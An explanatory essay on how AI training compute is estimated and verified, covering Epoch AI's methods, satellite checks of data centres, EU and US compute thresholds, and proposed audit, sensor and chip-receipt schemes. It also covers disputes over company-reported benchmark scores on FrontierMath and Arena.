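Many developers no longer publish training-compute figures. Epoch AI's database uses a reported figure when there is one. Otherwise its staff estimate the number of operations from the model's size and training data if they can, or from the hardware and how long it ran. For ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020, they knew only that training took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia V100s. They assumed that the chips used 16-bit arithmetic and ran at 30% of their peak speed, which gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

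If the hardware is secret too, Epoch can infer compute from test scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then estimates how much compute would normally produce the unknown model's score. The "known" figures mostly come from developers. The method also assumes that models trained with similar compute get similar scores, which was badly wrong for DeepSeek-V3. Epoch notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as V3 and did significantly worse on benchmarks. A curve fitted to models like Llama would have greatly overestimated V3's compute. The method would also overestimate the compute of a model trained to do well on the benchmarks.

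Epoch attaches one of three labels to its figures, each standing for a 90% range:

| Label | Range | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | Reported directly, or with only utilisation missing |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | Some details ambiguous, such as the arithmetic precision |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Credible ranges for unreported chips and time |

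Epoch labels its compute estimate for GPT-4 Speculative because it relied on second-hand reports about the chips and the training time. A Speculative estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have a range from about 10²⁴ to nearly 10²⁷. Epoch is open about this uncertainty, but its labels don't account for dishonesty. If a developer states its compute, model size and data directly, Epoch labels the entry Confident because it sees little room for error, and a false statement would get the same label.

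Epoch does not sell models or chips. Philanthropic grants, chiefly from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), have paid for much of its work, and AI companies have also commissioned work from it, including a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI. These ties give it no obvious reason to overstate or understate a particular model's compute. Its dependence on developers for data seems a bigger problem than its funding.

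### Looking at data centres from above

Even when a company says nothing about a training run, it cannot easily hide a building that draws as much power as a city. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on a site limits how many chips can run there. Epoch's researchers identify chillers, fans and gas turbines in satellite and drone images, estimate how much power the site could support, and use that to estimate how many chips it could run.

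They had a chance to test a developer's claim in January 2026, when Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis had reached one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Epoch's reading of the images was that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which it updated in August, gives the power available to the computing equipment and the equivalent number of H100 chips:

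| Date in 2026 | Power for computing | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| 6 April | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| 15 June | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

Musk's figure was about four times too high in January, unless he meant the power the site would eventually draw, but it was nearly right five months later. Epoch's forecast was also too early. It had projected 1.4 million H100 equivalents for 2026, but now expects no increase from June's 1.1 million until early 2027.

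Epoch's figures are less independent of the company than its use of satellite images suggests. SpaceX, xAI's parent, listed the site's capacity in the filing it made before selling shares to the public: clusters of about 210 and 220 MW and a further expansion of over 400 MW, about 830 MW in total. All three of Epoch's power figures are about 1.14 times the running total from this filing, so they appear to be the company's numbers converted to a broader definition of power. Epoch uses the images mainly to date each stage and check its rough size. For June, it calculates that the cooling could support about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW, both somewhat less than its published 946 MW.

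This is still a fairly good check. Musk's announcement failed it, and the filing roughly passed. The filing may have been more accurate because investors can sue over false statements in a share filing.

Outsiders can learn much less about a training run from a building. At 30% utilisation, Colossus 2 as it stood in June could have performed 10²⁵ FLOP on a single model in about eight and a half hours, and 10²⁶ in about three and a half days, but satellite images cannot show whether it was used that way. Epoch lists the site's users as Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and the owner, now called SpaceXAI. The chips they use may be training models, running experiments or answering customers.

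Companies that rent their computing are even harder to observe. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* starts from the company's own statement that its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch then has to judge what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt.

### Laws that begin at a number of FLOP

An error of a factor of three may not matter much to someone studying trends, but it matters more when a legal duty begins at a fixed number. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. California's and New York's laws on the most advanced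 models use a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶.

The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued that July let developers use either of the two standard formulas, or any other method. The estimate must be accurate to within 30% "in the providers' best judgement", and developers must document their assumptions. If Alder estimated Heron's compute at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵ and the estimate would still be within the permitted error. Since the estimate is below the threshold, Alder would have no reason to notify anyone.

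The Commission's 30% error margin is reasonable for developers, who can measure their own utilisation, but it is much harder to meet when utilisation is assumed. In two of its worked examples, the Commission knows only the chip-hours and assumes 50% utilisation. If the true utilisation were 30%, the real compute would be 40% below the estimate, which is outside the margin.

Under all three laws, the developer does the counting. The Commission's annex on training compute requires no outside check. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can request information, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines. But the Office first needs a reason to ask, and a developer that decides it is below the threshold sends nothing that might raise suspicion. Outside estimates are too rough to make up for the missing check. Even with Epoch's best label,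 the true figure may be three times the estimate (200% higher) or a third of it, a much larger error than the 30% the Commission allows. DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is about a third of the European threshold, so an error of that size could put it at about the threshold. Such an estimate could justify an inquiry into a developer that claimed 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that looked like 10²⁶, but it couldn't settle a case near the threshold.

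*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 developers will have released between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 trained with more than 10²⁶. Epoch AI says that as the largest models move further beyond a fixed threshold, the smaller ones near it are less likely to be publicly documented. Accurate compute figures matter most for these smaller models.

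### What counts as training

All this assumes that everyone agrees on which compute to count. The 6 × parameters × tokens formula suits a model trained on a fixed set of texts, but developers now also train models on text generated by other models. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even data the developer discards, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Developers may leave out the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. They may also leave out the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, where a developer trains one model to imitate another.

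These choices can matter more than any arithmetic error. Suppose Heron has 50 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Crane, a larger, unreleased Alder model with 400 billion parameters, generated 9 trillion tokens for Heron, and Alder's staff kept the best 3 trillion. Training Crane took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, since Crane isn't being trained while it does so.

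| What Alder counts | Total in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Heron's own training | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| The above, plus writing the text it kept | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| The above, plus writing the text it discarded | 1.17 × 10²⁵ |
| The above, plus training Crane | 5.17 × 10²⁵ |

The Commission's rule gives the third total, which is above the European threshold. If Alder put all of Crane's text online, it could apparently leave out the compute used to generate it and return to the first total, well below the threshold, even though Heron would be the same model.

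Distillation further widens the gap between compute and capability. DeepSeek used about 800,000 of R1's worked answers to teach smaller models to reason. Epoch guesses that a set of this size holds about 6.4 billion tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the full set twice would take about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly one two-thousandth of the European threshold. The Commission's rule would also count the compute used to generate the answers if they were private, but not the compute used to train R1.

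DeepSeek-V3's figures have a similar gap. DeepSeek used a model in the R1 series to help teach V3 to reason, but the report lists only 5,000 chip-hours for all training that came after pre-training and the extension to longer texts. At $2 an hour that is $10,000, far too little to include the R1-series model's training. Patel and colleagues also allege that DeepSeek used data from OpenAI's models. A developer that did so would have trouble following the Commission's rule because it wouldn't know how many parameters the other company's model used to generate each token.

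Reinforcement learning needs a different calculation because the model generates its own training material. To estimate R1's compute, Epoch multiplied 8,000 training steps by 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer, which gives about 2 trillion tokens. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token (the model's unusual attention design increases the compute needed to generate text), the total is about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of V3's pre-training. Of these figures, Epoch had to guess the numbers of questions and answers, and halving the number of questions would halve the result. The Commission also lets developers leave out the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

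Developers may also exclude experiments that improve the final model only through what staff learn from them, but they have to count the compute that produced any weights they reuse. To check how Alder made this distinction, an outsider would need a record of what each large job was for and what became of its output, which neither formula can provide.

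## Can compute be verified without trusting the developer?

A developer can misdescribe a computing job in its records or leave the job out entirely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that these need different checks. An inspector can confirm every line of a developer's record of one job and still learn nothing about a job the developer never recorded.

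So far, no government routinely makes either check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report. Several methods could change this, but each requires trusting someone else, such as a cloud company or a chip maker. Much of the research concerns treaties between rival states, in which a government might cheat. A regulator checking a domestic company can often rely on less stringent verification.

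### The cloud company's records

When a developer rents chips, the cloud company has records of how many it supplied, for how long and at what price. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes using these records to check how much compute from American chips foreign cloud companies provide to their customers. The cloud company would use its allocation logs and bills to calculate each customer's compute with the usual chip-time formula. It would then compare the result with the chip-hours it billed, and report twice a year to the American export control agency or an accredited auditor.

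The chip-hours are the reliable part of such a report. If the cloud company can't measure utilisation, it may assume a default value, which introduces errors. The bill also doesn't show whether the chips were used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

Ansari rates cloud records as usable now, since cloud companies already keep them. Avellar and Grunewald call the audit itself "novel", because nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls, and rate its effectiveness as medium. They think it could be running in about a year. They also propose that cloud companies share information, because each company sees only its own part of a customer's computing. A developer that owns its data centre may have no cloud bills.

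Where bills exist, they have an advantage over most compute figures because both parties have a reason to check them. The customer loses money if a bill shows too many hours, and the cloud company loses money if it shows too few. An auditor who traces an invoice to the payment therefore has better evidence than a figure prepared for a regulator. But under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, the cloud company compiles the report, and neither side loses money if the reported figure is too low.

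Cloud companies may have good reasons to want reported compute to be low. If a rule limited how much compute they could sell to certain customers, an accurate report could reduce their sales. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also own stakes in AI developers that rent their chips, so they gain when those developers release products sooner. The owner of the Colossus 2 building is itself an AI developer and rents capacity to a competitor. Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that cloud companies could serve as trusted intermediaries for domestic regulation. That seems reasonable only if someone without a stake in the customer audits the cloud company too.

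### Making the books balance

Compute accounting compares all the compute a facility could have delivered with the uses its operator can document. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes three steps: the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, others verify the register, and the operator then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a prohibited training run.

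Suppose that Alder has 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that they run at 40% utilisation. In 30 days they deliver

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If Alder can document only 85% of this, the missing 15% is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the European threshold of 10²⁵. To rule out an undeclared run of that threshold size, Alder would have to account for over 90% of its compute for the month. Over a year it would have to account for more than 99%, because small daily amounts of undocumented compute add up. Ruling out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the American states' threshold, is much easier because such a run would take nearly all of Alder's compute for a month or about 8% for a year.

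An inspector could reasonably ask Alder to explain a gap of 15%, but would be wrong to treat it as a violation or as evidence that Alder trained a secret model. Some chips will have been broken or idle, and staff may have run hundreds of small experiments without keeping good records.

The gap also depends on a number that is hard to measure. Inspectors can count chip-hours with electricity meters, but Baker and colleagues say there is no simple way to tell how fast a chip is calculating, even with such measurements. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, the hardware and the software. If Alder documents 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the month, small changes in assumed utilisation produce very different results:

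| Assumed utilisation | Compute available (FLOP) | Unexplained (FLOP) | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 9.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.3 × 10²⁵ | 3% |
| 40% | 10.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 15% |
| 45% | 11.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 25% |

Baker and colleagues would have inspectors assume a high utilisation, so that a developer can't gain unmonitored compute by running its chips more efficiently than expected. But an honest developer with inefficient software then couldn't explain where its compute went. They suggest basing the assumption on what developers achieve in practice, and giving slower developers technical help to reach it.

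Chips often do the same calculation twice, which further complicates verification. Calculating how to adjust a model's parameters requires intermediate results from when the model processed the text. Storing these takes up scarce memory, so training software often discards some of them and calculates them again later. A run's model FLOP is the number of operations it needs, each counted once, while its hardware FLOP is the number the chips actually perform, including repeats.

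The usual formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives model FLOP. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, which accounts for 2 of the 6, the chips perform 8 FLOP instead, so a training run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP requires about 1.33 × 10²⁵. Suppose other repeated work, such as redoing steps after a crash, raises the total to 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector who compared this total with the declaration would find a third of the chips' work unexplained, even though the developer had hidden nothing.

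The inspector therefore needs to know how much recalculation is normal for this software, and a generous allowance would leave room for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues consider capping the ratio of hardware to model FLOP. The strictest cap would forbid recalculation, which would make training substantially less efficient. Their working paper lists estimating utilisation and the expected power draw of a given job among the unsolved research problems. Compute accounting with tight margins is still a proposal, though a rough version could already show that a facility is too small or too busy for a very large undeclared run.

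### Repeating a sample of the work

Compute accounting is only as accurate as the declarations it relies on. An inspector could test those declarations by repeating some of the work, but repeating a whole training run would take about as much compute as the original. Even a full repeat wouldn't settle whether the declarations were true. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honestly conducted runs that start from different random parameters produce different, equally valid models.

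Short stretches of training are easier to repeat. If the developer saves the state of the model and the exact order of the data, an inspector can redo a few steps and should get nearly the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences. The number of stretches needed depends on how much of the record might be false. If 5% of equal stretches are false, and the inspector can recognise a false one, checking *n* stretches at random finds at least one with probability of about

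1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If 5% of a run's record is false, an inspector who checks 60 randomly chosen stretches has a 95% chance of finding at least one false stretch. The number is the same for long and short runs, so the inspector checks a smaller share of the record as runs grow. If only 1% of the record is false, the inspector needs to check about 300 stretches for the same chance.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) tried a check of this kind on the fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) of a model with 7 billion parameters. The record was sealed before a random draw chose which steps to check, so nobody could prepare those steps in advance. Training took 363 seconds. The checking program replayed 34 steps, including repeats, in about 145 seconds, or two-fifths of the training time. This is a large overhead for a small job, but the test shows that the procedure can run from start to finish.

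Large runs are harder to verify because thousands of chips work on each step together. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run designed so that an auditor can replay any step on a single device. The run's arithmetic gives identical results down to the last bit, and the order of its data doesn't depend on how many machines take part. But a step that kept 10,000 chips busy for ten seconds would take a single chip about 28 hours at the same efficiency, if the model fitted in its memory. The developer also has to plan for replays before training begins.

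Whoever repeats a developer's computation to check it needs access to the model and its data, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart call for a data centre that all parties trust to protect these secrets, and admit that this is "a tall order". Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector supply and guard the chips while the developer controls what information leaves the building. They also warn that matching results may not prove that the declared computation took place, so inspectors would need further tests of the code and data. Ansari rates this whole approach as requiring research and development. Even if it worked perfectly, it would confirm only the jobs that the developer had declared.

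### Sensors outside the chip

A sensor on a power cable can detect unrecorded computing work. Training shows up in the power readings because it uses about three times as much energy per token as inference (running a finished model to produce answers), according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, but two later papers report them.

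In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, trained a small model or ran inference. Kimpson trained a detector on the permitted work, idling and inference, to flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson tried to disguise. Used as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

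That false-alarm rate is low for one chip but high for a data centre. If it held for all 100,000 of Alder's chips, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour, and even a sample of 100 chips would produce about 11 an hour. The true rate could be several times higher or lower, because Kimpson's estimate rests on a single alarm.

The detector also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for nearly all the idle time, so an inspector would notice the mistake. But if the operator trained a model during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson didn't test the detector against an operator that adapts to it.

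A power meter for a whole building would be much easier to install than a sensor for every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of large training runs, in which thousands of chips calculate together and then pause about once a second to exchange results. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute observations and raised false alarms in 1% of observations that contained no training. At that rate, a full day of 288 observations without training would produce about three false alarms.

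Detection improves with longer monitoring. Over a day, the method caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise the researchers found, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, that disguise also required 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model. These results are encouraging, but all the power data was simulated rather than measured in a real data centre. The method also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle could trigger a false alarm.

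Both methods work best at a facility that claims to do no large-scale training. Alder openly trains models, so an inspector would learn little from detecting training there. Neither method measures how many FLOP a run used. Baker and colleagues hope that finer measurements could show whether each job matches its declaration, but this is still a research problem.

Network sensors could check the declarations more directly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped hash (a short digital fingerprint) of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The inspector wouldn't need to keep the data itself. The method would not cover undeclared data centres.

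For both power and network sensors, the inspector has to trust whoever makes, installs and guards the equipment. The developer needs some assurance too, since a network sensor could also be used to spy. Baker and colleagues suggest open designs that both sides inspect.

Inspectors could use readings from the chips' own sensors without installing anything, but they would then depend on the chip maker and on software that the operator may control. According to Kimpson, Rahman and Tajdari used such readings to identify training with 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, but detected only 43% of it when it was disguised most effectively. Chip makers also don't always state how accurate the readings are. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia's documentation gives no accuracy figure for the total-energy counter on its GA100 chip.

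### Receipts from the chips

A chip could count its own operations and sign a record of them with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the record came from that chip and that nobody had altered it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a separate processor beside each AI chip, or group of chips, in a sealed enclosure. These processors could combine their records to show, for example, that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure.

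This would avoid much of the guesswork about utilisation. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari considers its counters a weak basis for checking a dishonest owner because Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. A receipt also covers only the chips that issue one, so inspectors would still need to know that no other chips were used.

The security of existing chips is another weak point. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in security technology from Intel and its competitor AMD. Some flaws are in the hardware itself, so the chip maker can't fix them with an update. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper resistance, privacy and the long time needed to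 deploy new hardware among the main unsolved problems.

Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are developing software to produce a credible record of how a developer trained a model, using chips' existing security features. The UK AI Security Institute has used similar features to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot is evidence that outsiders can test a model privately, but not that they can measure its training compute. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 the security features on Nvidia's chips did not yet support work spread across several chips, which all large training runs require.

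Receipts shift much of the inspector's trust to the company that designs the chip. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to the developers under inspection and has invested in some of them. It would lose sales if records showed that its chips had gone to banned customers. But O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring could persuade governments to allow exports to more countries. A chip maker could therefore profit from any monitoring system that governments trust, even an inaccurate one. Baker and colleagues advise inspectors to measure a chip's peak speed themselves, in case its maker is colluding with the developer.

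Exporters may also prefer not to know too much about their customers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under American law, Nvidia and the companies that build servers from its chips are generally not responsible for what resellers do with them unless they have "knowledge" of a planned violation. The rules forbid them from deliberately avoiding such knowledge, but deliberate avoidance may be hard to prove. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The allegations include staging a fake inspection. Whatever the court decides, the case is a reason not to rely on suppliers alone to vouch for their customers.

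Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in receipts would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI development after a manufacturer begins serious work on them. Adding a separate device to existing chips could be faster but might be easier to bypass. In the meantime, regulators could interview staff, protect whistleblowers, and send inspectors to count chips and examine logs, none of which requires new technology. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well interviews and whistleblowing would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to their employer.

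## What has happened when interested parties reported test results?

The best-documented disputes over AI test scores were about which version of a model earned a score, how many attempts it took, and what the harness allowed the model to do.

### A mathematics test that OpenAI paid for

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, in November 2024 with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of them, when no other model had solved more than about 2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI's funding of the test became public only with that announcement.

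Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved, which it requested before the benchmark's November launch and received before the o3 announcement. At first Epoch disclosed only the partnership. It didn't explain who owned the problems and who could see the answers until contributors and researchers had raised concerns. The agreement didn't stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, but many of them didn't know.

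OpenAI staff denied using the problems to train o3 or guide its development. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them, and Epoch's staff argued that developers benefit from a test their models haven't seen. But nobody could check the denial in December, because Epoch hadn't yet finished a hold-out set, a group of problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and when Epoch ran its own test, the model solved about 10% of the problems. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that the model had performed worse than OpenAI originally stated. The gap between the two results is too large to be luck. If OpenAI used the 180 problems in the test's first version and Epoch used the 290 in a later one, the standard error of the difference is only about 4 percentage points.

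Differences in method could explain the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing per question or the older set of problems. The model OpenAI released also used less computing than the one it tested in December. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results included a lower score that matched Epoch's. OpenAI's research chief said at the time that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings".

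So a careful reader in December could have learned roughly what Epoch found in April. OpenAI had two true figures, and its interest shows in its choice to lead with the higher one. That figure was two and a half times the other, and customers could not reproduce it with the released model.

The hold-out set later made it possible to look for signs that OpenAI's access to the solutions had raised its scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate results for GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model. Tier 4 is the hardest group of problems.

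| | Solutions OpenAI had | Solutions Epoch held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Neither difference is statistically significant. In Tiers 1–3, the gap is in the direction we would expect if access had helped. With only 53 held-out problems, its margin of error is about 15 points either way, so a real advantage of 5 or even 10 points could easily go undetected. OpenAI could also read those problems, though not their solutions. In Tier 4, Epoch withheld both the held-out problems and their solutions, and the model did better on these than on the problems OpenAI had seen. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight Tier 4 problems GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 that Epoch had held out.

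By September 2026, there was much less reason to suspect that access to solutions explained OpenAI's scores on the hardest problems. OpenAI reports that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 98% on Tier 4, which had 41 private problems after Epoch removed seven that summer. Astra therefore missed one. Even if all seven removed problems came from the 20 that were held out, Astra must have solved at least 12 problems that OpenAI had never seen, provided Epoch kept the remaining 13 secret. Access to solutions cannot explain that, but once a model gets nearly everything right, the test can no longer show which of the best models is better.

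Epoch removed the seven problems as part of a much larger repair. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and dropped 12. Every score from before June 2026, including those from Epoch's own runs, therefore came from a partly faulty test. Epoch gained nothing by these errors, and a sponsor with no stake in the scores would not have prevented them.

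OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, but Epoch has set different rules for its newer tests. One consists of unsolved problems, for which Epoch has written programs that check proposed solutions. Epoch charges for the use of these programs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on the open problems commits to granting access uniformly and giving no one exclusive rights. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with a budget of $300 per problem for every model. Astra solved two problems, or 3%. A sponsor of such a test can't see the answers early because nobody has them, but whoever picks the problems and sets the budget can still affect which models do well.

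### Twenty-seven private variants

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena then converts millions of votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating players from the results of their matches. On Arena's scale,

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400)).

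A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the time, while a lead of 11 points means less than 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and worked out which companies were behind the anonymous models. They traced 27 private variants to Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had 10 and academic laboratories had none. A company could see all its variants' scores, release one variant, and leave the other scores unpublished.

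Arena replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as Arena had room for. It said larger companies submitted more because they built more. It also said that it published scores only for models that the public could use, to stop providers from reporting their highest test score. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found this disappointing because it didn't address the main complaint, which was that a company could test dozens of variants and release the one that scored highest without misreporting anything.

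The two sides also disagreed about how much a company gains by this. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent figures: about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the result depended on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. In its own analysis, the gain was around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrank to zero as new votes came in.

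In a small experiment on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of about 20 points either way, and four other companies' models fell between them. Arena correctly said that the margins overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise, but a company can exploit that noise by keeping the best of many scores. A margin of 20 points implies a standard error of about 11. By the calculation given earlier, luck alone would then add about 22 points to the best of 27 equally good variants, well below 100 points. A 22-point lead corresponds to winning only about 53% of contests, but 22 extra points could lift a model past several rivals.

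Variants also differ in ways that luck doesn't explain. Two versions of a larger model, both of which its developers considered good candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. Arena approves of companies using its site to find their best model. That is reasonable if the company's customers want what voters prefer, but less so if the company then presents the score as a measure of general ability.

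Meta entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 on LMArena, where it reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes this version's answers as longer and more engaging, with many emojis, while the version that Meta released to the public was more concise. Meta had labelled the entry as experimental, but in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the public version to the site and changed its rules.

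Some of the argument over the paper was about definitions. Arena complained that Singh and colleagues had put open models' share of the contests at only 8.8%, when its own statistics showed 40.9%. The paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. It has a separate figure, 29.7%, for models whose developers publish only the weights. The two add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

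Singh and colleagues had a stake too. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that their model seemed to appear in too few contests. They disclose this. As an opposed party, Cohere lost when the ranking erred in a competitor's favour, so it had reason to pay for months of checking that no ordinary visitor would have done. Its stake may also help explain why the paper's summary gives the 100-point estimate rather than the 50-point one.

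Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows several private variants, gives the results only to the provider and lets the provider withdraw a variant during testing. Nobody can stop a test of a publicly available model once it starts, and Arena publishes the score.

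Other changes do address the complaints. Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has retired. A company that gets a score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the score if it doesn't. The April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let a provider choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. The newer rules leave out this option.

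If a model went through anonymous testing, Arena also marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. In 2025 it had planned to do this only for companies that tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The label helps, but how much depends on whether Arena keeps the votes from anonymous testing. If a variant's score is 20 points too high by chance after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes on the released version will cut the error to about 10 points if Arena combines the two sets, and to about zero if it discards the first. Either way, the company can advertise the preliminary score in launch week, when it probably matters most.

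### What the leaderboards sell

When Meta tested its 27 variants, Arena was a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company in April 2025 and started selling a service called AI Evaluations that September. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), developers pay to have Arena's visitors assess their models, and receive the results with samples of the underlying votes and comments so that they can verify them. Roof and Drew report that the customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, and that investors valued the company at $1.7 billion.

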